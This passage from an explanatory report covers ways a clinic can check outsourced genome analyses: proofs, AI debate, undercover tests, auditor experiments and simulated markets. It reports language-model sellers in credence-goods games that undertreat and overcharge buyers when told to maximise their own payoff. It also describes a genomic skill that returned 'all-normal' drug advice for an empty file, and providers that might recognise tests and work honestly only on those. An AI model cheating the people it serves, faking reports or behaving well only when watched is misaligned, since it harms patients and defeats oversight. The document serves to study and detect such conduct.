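| Refereed delegation | At least one provider | A second provider and record-keeping | Needs exactly repeatable arithmetic |
| Rational proof | That the provider wants to earn more | One sample, but possibly enormous stakes | Needs a question with one right answer |
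| Attestation | The hardware manufacturer | A few per cent | No difficulty |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics | About 10,000 times the job or more | No difficulty |
| Random path | That forging a record is hard | Milliseconds | Needs some tolerance for rounding |

Attestation looks like the most practical choice for a clinic that buys routine analyses, if the provider offers it. Refereed delegation suits the conventional genome software, which is easier to make exactly repeatable than a language model.

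### What a valid proof leaves open

A successful check shows that a particular program, run on a particular file, produced a particular output. A program that ignores the file and prints "all normal" would pass all of these checks. The clinic therefore has to name the program in advance, and it needs an expert's advice to choose one. It needs that advice once for each version of the program rather than once for each patient.

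The clinic also has to specify the exact inputs. If it records the file's hash before sending the file, the provider can't substitute another patient's file. But the clinic can't tell from the hash whether a laboratory swapped two blood samples before making the file. The inputs include reference data, so the clinic has to specify which copy to use. Two honest providers that use copies of ClinVar from different months may get different results.

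The check also doesn't show that the program suits the patient. A program that uses a gene list drawn up for people of European ancestry will miss the same genes on every run and still produce a valid proof. Refereed delegation requires both providers to run identical software, so any fault in it affects both.

Finally, some of the work takes judgement rather than computation. Two careful experts can disagree about whether the evidence on an unfamiliar variant is strong enough to call it harmful, even if neither has made a computational error.

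### Debate as a search through an argument

Debate extends the search for a first difference to arguments of this kind. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other picks the claim it considers weakest. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose one system argues that a genetic variant is harmful because it is very rare, it damages a protein, and a published study found it in members of an affected family. The other system disputes the last claim, saying that the family carried a different variant in the same gene. The judge can check in the paper which variant the family had, without knowing how to weigh the three kinds of evidence. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million elementary claims.

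The idea has a basis in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Azar and Micali describe earlier work by Feige and Kilian on games in which two experts with unlimited computing power oppose each other before a referee with limited computing power. The referee can settle any problem in the class PSPACE after one round of messages. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the referee could not solve many of them alone.

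In refereed delegation, an honest provider can compare two records and find the exact step where they differ. An honest debater has a harder task, because they may be sure that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which claim is false. For example, an argument might depend on 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is only 37%, but the judge will probably uphold whichever claim the debater challenges. Deciding the debate on that one claim would therefore usually favour the wrong side.

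The elementary claims may also need expertise. Anyone can check which variant a family carried, but the question of whether a laboratory experiment reflects what happens in a patient's heart may not break down into parts that a layperson can judge. Debate also needs debaters of similar ability who gain by exposing each other's errors. If both earn more by agreeing on a template, neither will point out its faults, and the judge will have nothing to decide. Experiments are needed to find out how well non-expert judges do when the debaters compete.

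## Undercover tests of genetic laboratories and software

An undercover buyer who can't judge a genetic report can still choose the sample, decide what to tell the seller about it, and check whether the report reflects the sample or what she said. In a disguised-input test, she submits samples or files whose relation to each other she knows and the provider doesn't, then compares the reports. The test doesn't need the provider's cooperation, as cryptographic proofs and signed hardware reports do, or a second expert, as a debate does.

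### Twelve samples from one baby

*Nutrigenetic Testing* (Kutz, 2006) describes an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, of four websites that sold diet and lifestyle advice based on DNA. The websites charged $89 to $395 and claimed to examine between 4 and 19 genes. Customers posted a cheek swab and a questionnaire about their exercise, smoking, vitamins and food.

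The investigators bought 14 tests. They took twelve of the swabs from one nine-month-old girl, with her parents' consent, and two from an unrelated 48-year-old man. On the questionnaires, they described 14 made-up adults with different ages, weights and habits. For one of the girl's swabs, they described a 45-year-old male smoker who ate a lot of fat, and for another, a 72-year-old woman who had never smoked.

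Three of the websites, which supplied 11 of the tests, promised recommendations based on the customer's genes. Nine of those 11 tests used the baby's DNA, so advice based on DNA alone would have been the same in all nine. Instead, the advice matched the answers on the questionnaires. The websites told smokers to stop and people who had never smoked to keep avoiding it. They told customers who ate few vegetables to eat more and those who ate plenty to keep doing so.

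On its own, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the websites admitted that they took the questionnaire into account, and an honest adviser would tell a smoker to stop whatever her genes. The buyer has to change the DNA to find out whether it also affects the advice. The man's samples help with this. At the first website, his report listed different gene variants from the baby's but predicted exactly the same risks, including osteoporosis and heart disease.

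The supplements are better evidence. The first website recommended a "personalized" formula to all three of its customers for about $1,200 a year. The ingredients were identical, although the samples came from two people and the questionnaires described three ways of life. The investigators found a similar multivitamin at a local drug store for about $35 a year. The fourth website recommended the same pills to both the 45-year-old smoker and the 72-year-old non-smoker, at a cost of more than $1,880 a year. This shows only that the website ignored the questionnaires, because all three of its samples came from the baby.

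The investigators had also sent in swabs from a dog and a cat, along with some blank ones. The laboratories couldn't process any of these and returned them. A buyer who had tested the websites only with blank swabs would therefore have concluded that they did real work. That would have been partly right, since the laboratories apparently read the genes, but the advice that customers paid for was generic.

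Repeat samples also catch honest mistakes. One of the first website's two reports on the baby listed a variation in a gene called eNOS, and the other listed none. Experts told GAO that a competent laboratory should get the same answer from the same person every time. A single mismatch like this looks more like careless laboratory work than an invented result.

A buyer who compared the four websites would have learned much less than she might expect. Three of them sold the same test, developed by one company, and one laboratory analysed the DNA for all three.

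### Five people under true and false profiles

GAO repeated the exercise a few years later with companies that had better reputations. In *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests*, Kutz (2010) explains that the investigators bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 apiece. Five donors each sent every company two samples. They submitted one with their true details and the other with an invented age and medical history and, for four donors, a different race or ethnicity. The investigators didn't change anyone's sex because they thought the companies would notice. They then compared the predicted risks for 15 diseases.

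This design lets investigators check whether a company's predictions depend on the DNA by comparing its two reports on the same donor. They can separately check whether companies agree about what the DNA means by comparing different companies' reports on that donor.

Two of the companies gave nearly the same predictions under both profiles. One of them put the first donor in the same risk category for all 11 diseases it tested her for, whether her profile described a 37-year-old white woman or a 68-year-old African American woman. If the company had picked "low", "average" or "high" at random, all 11 would have matched about once in 177,000 tries. Different donors also got different predictions, so the company was not sending everybody the same stored report. GAO's tables therefore suggest that at least these two companies were analysing the DNA, although its summary focuses on the disagreements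 between companies.

The other two companies' predictions did change with the profile, though probably for a legitimate reason. One of them compared each customer with other people of the same sex and ethnicity. When the second donor, who is white, was listed as Asian, the company returned predictions for only six of the 15 diseases, and all six differed from those under her true profile. Most of the research it relied on covered people of European ancestry. The fourth donor's false profile kept him white but made him eight years younger and changed his medical history, and the same company's predictions for him didn't change for any disease. A false profile therefore works as a test only if it changes facts that the analysis should ignore.

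The companies did much worse at agreeing with one another, giving contradictory results on 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases for each donor's true profile. This was partly because they looked at different markers, the places in the DNA that studies have linked to a disease. One company used 5 markers for prostate cancer and another used 18.

The predictions also matched the donors' actual health poorly. The fourth donor had received a pacemaker 13 years earlier for an irregular heartbeat, but two companies put him at below-average risk of developing that condition. An expert told GAO that the most accurate method would be to collect $500, the DNA and the family's medical history, throw out the DNA, and predict from the history alone. If he was right, a provider that skipped the DNA analysis and used only the questionnaire would have been more accurate than one that analyzed the DNA. Disguised-input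 tests can't reveal which provider is more accurate, because they only show which inputs a report depends on.

A fifth company, an even clearer case, sold supplements that it said it blended to suit each customer's DNA. Every donor appeared to get a unique assessment, and the false profiles didn't seem to affect the results, so the company passed both parts of the test. But an expert called its claims about the donors' genes "nonsensical".

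Neither investigation shows how common generic reports are. GAO chose the companies deliberately rather than at random, and all of them sold directly to consumers, so Kutz warns against applying the findings to other companies. Laboratories that serve hospitals may well do better.

### Dogs sent as people and people sent as dogs

Journalists have run simpler versions of these tests. NBC Chicago's *DNA Test Says it Will Implement New Controls After NBC 5 Report* describes how reporters sent swabs from Bailey, a Labrador, to several companies that test human DNA. Most of the companies rejected the sample as unreadable. Orig3n, whose test cost $29, returned a seven-page report. It predicted that Bailey would have the muscle force for boxing and basketball and the heart for long bike rides, and suggested a personal trainer.

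A Canadian case is more informative because it used several samples. Louis Côté of Quebec sent three swabs to Viaguard Accu-Metrics. Two were his own, under different names, and the third came from his chihuahua, Snoopy. According to Motherboard, all three swabs got the same result of 12% Abenaki and 8% Mohawk ancestry. The broadcaster CBC then sent in samples from three employees from India and Russia. Gizmodo reports that these samples got the same mix as Côté's and Snoopy's, while the testing company 23andMe correctly identified the employees' Eurasian origins.

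The evidence against the company came from Snoopy and the CBC employees, whose DNA should have produced different results. Côté's own two swabs would not have exposed anything, because an honest laboratory should give one man the same result under two names, and so would a company that sends everybody the same report.

DNA My Dog, a company that identifies dog breeds, has made the reverse mistake. It reported that a New Hampshire woman was part bulldog. The company replied that one of her two swabs did contain dog DNA, according to CBS News, and since she had pets, contamination is a reasonable explanation. A reporter then swabbed her own cheek and sent samples to three companies. Two said they couldn't get a reliable result, but DNA My Dog described her as 40% Alaskan Malamute, 35% Shar-Pei and 25% Labrador, according to CBS Boston's *Pet DNA company sends back dog breed results from human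 sample*.

Another test suggests that a company may report dog breeds for a human sample even if it does analyze the DNA. Whole Dog Journal's *Recent News Report on Mixed-Breed Dog DNA Tests* reports that CBC sent samples from a person and a purebred Great Dane to four companies. DNA My Dog again found dog breeds in the human sample, but it identified the Great Dane as mostly Great Dane. Accu-Metrics (apparently the company that tested Snoopy) identified the Great Dane as a Chihuahua, which CBC had named on the form as the breed it most resembled. Both companies failed to reject a human sample, but only Accu-Metrics appears to have taken its answer from the form.

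Rando (2024) used this trick in a controlled experiment. The owners of 12 purebred dogs, each of a different breed, sent a swab to each of six companies. Half the dogs were registered with their own photograph and half with another dog's. According to CU Anschutz's *How Trustworthy Is Your Dog's DNA Test*, Casey Greene, one of the study's scientists, had heard that the companies ask for a photograph and wondered whether they were testing DNA at all.

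Five of the six companies always included the dog's registered breed in their results. The sixth usually missed it, and its answers often fit the dog in the photograph better than the DNA. To see what a company would report if it didn't analyze the DNA, the researchers had an image-recognition program guess the breeds from the photographs alone. The program made the same kind of mistake as the sixth company. Before ordering a test, a clinic could similarly write down what someone who had read only the patient's questionnaire would say.

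### Software that reported on an empty file

The same tests work on software, and they cost less because the buyer can copy and edit a file. ClawBio, a public library of skills for genomic agents, includes one that turns a patient's genetic data into drug advice. Corpas and colleagues report that, in the weeks after ClawBio's release, a computational biologist found that the skill, when given an empty file, returned "all-normal" results and recommended doses for 51 drugs.

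This could have been unintentional, because a program that fills gaps in a file with "normal" will mark every result normal when the file is blank. A doctor receiving the result would have seen a complete, ordinary-looking report.

The developers fixed the fault after the biologist's audit. In June 2026, Corpas and colleagues gave the current version an empty file, a file of unrelated content and a file containing only comments. The software stopped with an error message for all three, and it produced a full report from a valid file. Corpas created ClawBio and maintains it, so the check was not independent, but anyone can repeat it because the software is public.

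The researchers present this as an example of a perturbation test, which they use to decide whether software counts as an agent. The tester keeps the original input but alters an intermediate result, for example by making a tool return an unexpected error, and checks whether the software changes its plan. Software that rebuilds a broken index file and carries on would pass, but a fixed sequence of programs would not.

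The perturbation test therefore measures whether software adapts, not whether its result is genuine. An agent could recover from every error and still paste an old disease section into the report. A fixed program that reads every variant in the patient's file would fail the test, even though all its work was genuine. The ClawBio example also fits the definition loosely, because the researchers disturbed the input rather than an intermediate result. A simple rule to stop when the file is invalid would pass.

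Like the laboratories that returned GAO's blank swabs, the repaired software now rejects empty input. This is an improvement, but one report from one valid file doesn't show that the report depended on the file's contents. To check that, the tester needs a second valid file with different variants.

### Which shortcuts each test catches

A clinic can combine these ideas into three tests. It can send the same genome with different cover stories, different genomes with the same story, and no genome at all. Each test catches some shortcuts and misses others. In the table, bold marks a result that shows the provider took a shortcut.

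| How the provider produces the findings | Same genome, different stories | Different genomes, same story | No genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses the genome | Same findings | Different findings | Refuses |
| Sends everyone one stored report | Same findings | **Same findings** | **Sends a report** |
| Follows the questionnaire | **Different findings** | **Same findings** | **Sends a report** |
| Invents findings for each order | **Different findings** | Different findings | **Sends a report** |
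| Picks a stored report by file size | Same findings | Different findings | **Sends a report** |

If a provider reports the same findings for a genome under different stories, it did not take them from the story or make them up for each order. If its findings differ between genomes, it did not reuse a single stored report or rely on the questionnaire. A refusal to report on an empty file rules out very little, because a provider cheating in any of these ways can add a quick check that the file is readable.

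A provider that picks a stored report by file size passes both of the tests that use real genomes. Easily read cues like this also defeat payments for agreement. The clinic can catch the provider by adding a few harmless comments to the second copy of the file, which changes its size but not its genetic content. A more careful cheat might pick the stored report by a few actual variants, and the clinic would then need a genome whose correct findings it already knows.

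The genomes have to differ in a way that an honest report would mention. If 5% of patients have an actionable variant, two patients chosen at random should both get "nothing found" about 90% of the time, so identical disease sections wouldn't prove that the provider skipped the analysis. The drug sections are more likely to differ, but comparing them won't catch a provider that runs only the drug analysis and pastes in the rest.

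The most precise test uses two copies of one file, with a single well-understood harmful variant added to one copy. The provider should report that variant only for the edited copy, and the other findings should be the same for both. The clinic needs a geneticist's help once, to choose the variant and edit the file properly. After that, someone with no training in genetics, such as a receptionist, could compare the reports.

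She should compare the reports' findings and ignore their wording, since honest reports can be worded alike or differently. In GAO's 2010 investigation, all the donors received the same descriptions of treatments and prevention, regardless of their predicted risks.

### How many test orders the clinic needs

One test is enough for a provider that always sends templates. A provider that sends them only when it is busy is harder to catch. Suppose that it uses a template for 10% of orders, chosen without regard to which ones are tests, and that a test exposes 90% of the templates it receives. Some templates escape because they happen to match the right answer. Each test order then has a 9% chance of exposing the provider, and the chance that at least one of 25 does so is

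1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.90)²⁵ = 1 − 0.91²⁵ ≈ 90%.

| Share of orders answered with a template | Chance that 25 tests catch at least one | Tests needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Almost certain | 1 |
| 50% | Almost certain | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 25 |
| 1% | 20% | 255 |

At $200 a report, 25 tests cost $5,000. That is a lot for a small clinic but very little for a group of hospitals that buys from the same provider.

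These figures cover only dishonest providers, but honest ones can also fail tests. If honest providers failed 5% of tests, 72% of them would fail at least one of 25 tests. If they failed only one test in 1,000, about 2.5% would. The clinic should therefore base its tests on findings that an honest provider almost never gets wrong, and repeat a failed test before it accuses anyone. A laboratory that misread one gene, as in the eNOS case, will probably get it right the second time.

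Tests can also deter template reports even if they catch few of them. With the $1,000 penalty from the earlier spot-check example, about 5% of orders must be tests, which adds roughly $11 to the cost of each real report. A skilled checker would have to examine about the same share of reports, but the clinic can score the tests itself.

### Samples with agreed answers

Comparing two reports shows whether the findings depend on the genome, but both reports can be wrong. To test accuracy, the clinic needs a reference sample for which experts have already agreed on the correct answer. For software that finds variants, Corpas and colleagues point to Genome in a Bottle, a public collection of human genomes whose variants researchers have worked out in great detail. For drug advice, they mention published guidelines that link gene versions to prescriptions.

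A clinic can use Genome in a Bottle samples to check whether a provider found the right variants, but not whether it judged an unfamiliar one correctly. A provider could score perfectly on these public genomes and still paste ready-made text into the disease section of patients' reports. The clinic would do better to add samples from past patients who consent and whose harmful variants another laboratory has confirmed.

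Laboratories already undergo proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them known samples and marks the results. The US rules for clinical laboratories require it, but Kutz noted in 2006 that they had no category for genetic testing and therefore no requirements specific to it. Evidence of this kind is still scarce for genomic agents. Corpas and colleagues reviewed four such systems and found that none had published tests across several independent sites, which the reviewers consider necessary for clinical use.

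In announced proficiency testing, the laboratory knows which samples are tests, while in blind testing they arrive as ordinary patients' orders. An announced test shows what a laboratory can do when it tries, so it can reveal faulty equipment or a bad method. It is almost useless for detecting template reuse, because a provider that sends templates to 10% of its patients can do all the announced samples properly and get a perfect score.

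A clinic that runs both announced and blind tests can learn from the gap between their results. Suppose a provider gets 98% of announced samples right, and a template would get 10% right. If the provider answered one blind order in ten with a template, it would get about 89% of similar blind samples right. But a gap of nine points could easily arise by chance in 25 tests, so measuring it properly would take hundreds. Blind tests are also more work to run, because someone has to invent a believable patient for each one and keep the result out of real patients' records.

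### Providers that recognise a test

The main objection to these tests is that a provider may recognise them and do honest work only on those. If the provider in the earlier example recognised half of them, the chance of catching it with 25 tests would fall from 90% to 68%, and the clinic would need about 50 tests to restore the 90% chance. If the provider recognised all of them, it could not be caught this way, however many tests the clinic sent.

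Dog swabs and empty files are the easiest tests to recognise. After the report about Bailey, Orig3n told NBC Chicago that it had added controls to reject such samples, and ClawBio's developers made their software reject empty files. Both changes protect customers, but repeating those tests would now reveal little about the rest of the provider's work.

Public reference genomes have a similar weakness. Anyone can download them, so a provider can compare each new file with the public ones and take extra care when it finds a match. Corpas and colleagues worry that developers will tune their software to the public samples until a good score is weak evidence of how well the software works for other patients. They suggest withholding some reference samples until a system is submitted for evaluation, and changing the public ones from time to time. Both measures would also make tests harder to recognise.

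Sending the same genome twice is riskier than it was for GAO in 2006. Many people would share the same versions of the 4 to 19 genes tested then, but a whole genome identifies one person (or a pair of identical twins). A provider that keeps its old files can spot the repeat and send back its earlier findings, which makes even an invented report look consistent. The clinic can avoid this by using each genome only once with each provider and comparing the findings with a known answer. Software that checks which variants usually occur together may also flag an edited file, so genomes from real patients with confirmed findings are safer.

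A clinic that already buys reports has an advantage over an undercover investigator, because it can hide tests among real orders from the same account, on the same forms. A provider that can't tell which files belong to patients has to treat every order as a possible test, and if it mistakes real orders for tests, it will do more of the work honestly. Recognising tests therefore helps a provider cheat only if it can also be fairly sure which orders are real.

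The clinic can therefore tell the provider that some orders will be tests, as long as it doesn't say which. It should put this in the contract, because a provider that fails a test could otherwise use its terms of service to dispute the penalty. Orig3n, for example, pointed out that its terms required customers to confirm that the swab was their own.

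## Experiments on expert fraud and on paid auditors

Undercover tests can catch a seller that cheats, but they rarely show what would have kept it honest. To learn that, researchers have to change the rules for some sellers and compare them with the rest. Economists have done this with students in a laboratory, with repair shops, with pollution auditors in India and, since 2025, with language models.

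### A repair market in the laboratory

Dulleck and Kerschbamer, working with Matthias Sutter, turned their model of credence goods into a game and had 936 students play it for money. Each group had four sellers and four buyers and played 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. Only the expensive treatment could solve a major problem. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer.

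The seller posted a price for each treatment, and the buyer decided whether to trade. The seller then learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and chose which price to charge. Players who didn't trade received 1.6 points. A seller who gave the cheap treatment for a major problem saved four points, which were worth one euro.

The researchers switched four features on and off, which made 16 versions of the game. Liability ruled out undertreatment, and verifiability ruled out overcharging. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let buyers choose among all four sellers.

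If sellers care only about money, the market should collapse when buyers have no protection and meet sellers at random. Every seller would give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Buyers would then be cured half the time and would pay at most 3 points, leaving the seller a profit of 1 point, less than the 1.6 points a seller earns by not trading. Adding either liability or verifiability should be enough to make everyone trade and every seller choose the right treatment.

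| Protection for buyers | Predicted trade | Actual trade | Major problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 100% | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 100% | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 82% | Impossible | 81% |

Liability worked almost as well as predicted, but verifiability made practically no difference, partly because of the prices sellers posted. Verifiability should lead sellers to post prices with equal profit margins, such as 6 and 10, but only about 4% of the posted pairs had equal margins. The most popular pair, 6 and 8, looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 points on average, but the seller makes 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

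Equal margins didn't guarantee honesty either. Sellers who posted them gave the expensive treatment for 40% of minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 points either way, but a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one. The researchers suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer and will choose the expensive treatment to avoid it when doing so costs them nothing.

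Some sellers were more honest than the theory predicted. With no protection for buyers, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and roughly as many gave the cheap one every time.

Reputation mainly changed buyers' behavior. In the unprotected market, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of major problems. Competition lowered the average price paid from about 7.1 to 5.4 points and raised trade to 73%, but did not improve treatment. The best result without liability came from combining verifiability, competition and reputation, which reduced undertreatment to 36% and achieved 46% of the possible gains.

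The students learned after each round whether the seller had solved their problem, so they could stop trading once a seller had cheated them. A clinic that buys genome reports doesn't get this feedback.

The failure of verifiability is less worrying for the clinic because the clinic knows that it needs a genuine analysis for every patient. If it can verify whether the provider did one, it can refuse to pay for a template. The students didn't know which treatment they needed, so knowing which one they had received didn't tell them whether it was right.

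### Planted customers

Real sellers cheat too, often by selling customers more than they need. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews experiments in which researchers posed as ordinary customers. A patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. Dentists did so more often when the patient appeared less well off. In a study of taxi drivers, about 45% took at least a short detour and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance. More than half of the repairs garages made during undercover visits were unnecessary.

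Austrian computer repair shops were also more dishonest when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay. They mostly billed for too many hours, but some also replaced parts that worked. Customers' knowledge seems to help less than one might hope. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a field experiment on repairs in which customers who could diagnose the problem themselves fared no better, although online ratings improved outcomes. Unlike the students in the laboratory, who knew only their own experience, customers who use ratings can learn from each other's.

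These fraud rates don't include sellers who skip the work. A dentist who barely looked at the patient's teeth and said everything was fine would count as honest in the Swiss study. To catch him, the researchers would have had to send a patient with a cavity they already knew about.

### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The best field evidence on checking auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They also had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report.

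In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that a proper audit, with three visits and a set of laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) for a typical textile plant. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Judging by the prices alone, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

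The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so the plant had no control over his pay.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the rate, but these back-checks came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
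- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check.

### What the back-checks found

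Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

Part of this pattern looks more like template reuse than favouritism. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors reported, and an auditor trying to please his client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

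The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules.

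The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, so capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

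Accurate reports could change the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why they cut their pollution the most. Similarly, a clinic's provider is unlikely to change if the clinic pays for an honest checker but ignores the problems he reports.

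### Which parts of the package mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, payment from a common pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would have worked alone. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats his readings. Back-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be hired again, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee won't cover the cost of the measurements.

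Pay for accuracy started a year later, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system, with no similar change under the old one. This evidence is weaker than a random comparison, because something else might have changed for the same auditors at the same time. There is also a hint that back-checks mattered on their own, since audit firms that had recently had one at a plant under the old system reported more accurately for such plants afterwards.

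The bonuses can't be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant and taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate, so an auditor who cared only about the bonus would have kept inventing figures. Reports were also already more truthful in the first year, when there was no bonus. Fear of losing future work or certification probably explains the rest, though some auditors may simply have preferred to do the job properly once the fee covered the cost.

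The easiest part for a clinic to copy is taking the choice of checker away from the provider. A provider that supplies its own "independent review" with each report has recreated the old system in Gujarat. Back-checks are also easier for a clinic in one way, because a factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two readings, but a genome file doesn't. Because emissions vary, auditors in Gujarat couldn't predict what the second reading would show, so back-checks could replace Rahman's planted faults there.

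Pay for accuracy is harder to transfer. Unlike pollution readings, judgments of an unfamiliar variant don't follow a standard procedure, so the bonus would penalize honest disagreement. The Gujarat formula also ranked auditors against each other, so a quarter of them would have received the lowest rate even if all had been honest.

The regulator adopted much of the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. The conflict of interest is still a concern elsewhere in India. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) raises it when discussing a new scheme for using outside auditors.

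### Language models as buyers and sellers

Researchers have begun to run the laboratory game with language models in both roles. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with nearly the same costs and payoffs as the student experiment. Four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers in a single round. The study varied the buyers' protection and the objective in the seller's instructions. Some sellers had no stated objective, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise their combined payoff.

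In all 320 simulated markets without liability, none of the 1,280 AI buyers ever traded, whether or not the treatment was verifiable and whatever the seller's objective. With liability, every AI buyer traded. In a matching online experiment with human buyers, about two-thirds traded without any protection.

The AI buyers were right to distrust sellers that had no stated objective or a selfish one, because those sellers planned to cheat. But the buyers couldn't see a seller's objective, so they also refused honest sellers and missed good deals. The seller told to maximise the total payoff chose the right treatment but still overcharged under liability, because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. The seller told to care about fairness undertreated about half of the major problems under verifiability.

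In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 and added 16-round markets. The newer model was a less cautious buyer. In the single-round game with verifiability, every buyer traded with the sellers that had no stated objective. Those sellers charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which made undertreating more profitable, and they undertreated. A buyer could expect to earn 1 point from such a deal, compared with 1.6 for staying out.

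In the longer games, sellers lowered their prices and almost all buyers soon took part. The buyers seemed to look at the price and ignore the seller's incentives. The table compares how often sellers undertreated major problems in these games with the rate among students in the same kind of competitive market.

| Seller | No protection | Reputation only | Verifiability only | Verifiability and reputation |
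|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

One sentence in the models' instructions mattered far more than any market rule except liability. Verifiability and reputation together halved undertreatment among students but hardly affected the selfish models. However, models told to be fair often gave the expensive treatment for minor problems. Those told to maximise the total payoff set their prices so low that they lost money in the unprotected market, which a company couldn't sustain for long.

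Erlei and Meub also report that AI markets were often more efficient than human ones, but their income figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. In the unprotected market with selfish sellers, every seller undertreated and the average price was 3.95 points. Buyers who traded should therefore have earned about 1 point per trade, and those who stayed out 1.6. The reported average is 2.5, which would require far more than the stated half of problems to be minor.

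Disclosing the instructions may help. In another part of the 2025 study, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective, and human buyers then decided whether to trade. Without any other protection, 80% of buyers traded if they could see the chosen objective and 66% if they couldn't. Buyers moved away from selfish models towards ones that maximised the total payoff. But the researchers guaranteed that the disclosure was true. A real provider could publish one set of instructions and use another, so buyers would need proof of which was running, such as a signed hardware report that covers the instructions as well as the model.

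### How far the results apply to AI providers

The students played for small stakes, and the AI sellers in the simulated markets played for imaginary ones. The prompts called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told the models to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy. A model that cheats in such a game may not cheat when a clinic asks it to analyse a patient's genome and there are no points to win. The results are better evidence of how an agent would behave if a company told it to maximise profit, since both models readily followed that kind of instruction.

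Repeating a simulation 50 times also shows only how consistently one model responds to one set of instructions, not how 50 different sellers would behave. Even the two models tested disagree about when to buy, and both are now well behind the best systems. Results from human experiments depend on the participants too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics sold more unnecessary services than other participants did, so experiments with students may understate fraud in a trade where overselling is a habit.

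The biggest gap in all these laboratory games and simulations is carried over from the original model. The seller received a free and perfect diagnosis, so it could not save effort by skipping one. The auditors in Gujarat most resemble a genome provider that sends templates, because they saved money by reporting measurements they had never taken.

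## What AI agents' records show about work claimed and work done

The auditors in Gujarat left no record of which measurements they had skipped, so the researchers had to send somebody back to the factories. An AI agent usually leaves an execution log, which records the commands it ran, the data they received and the output they produced. Anyone with the log and the finished report can compare the work the agent claims with the work it did.

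### Fifteen research problems with no known answer

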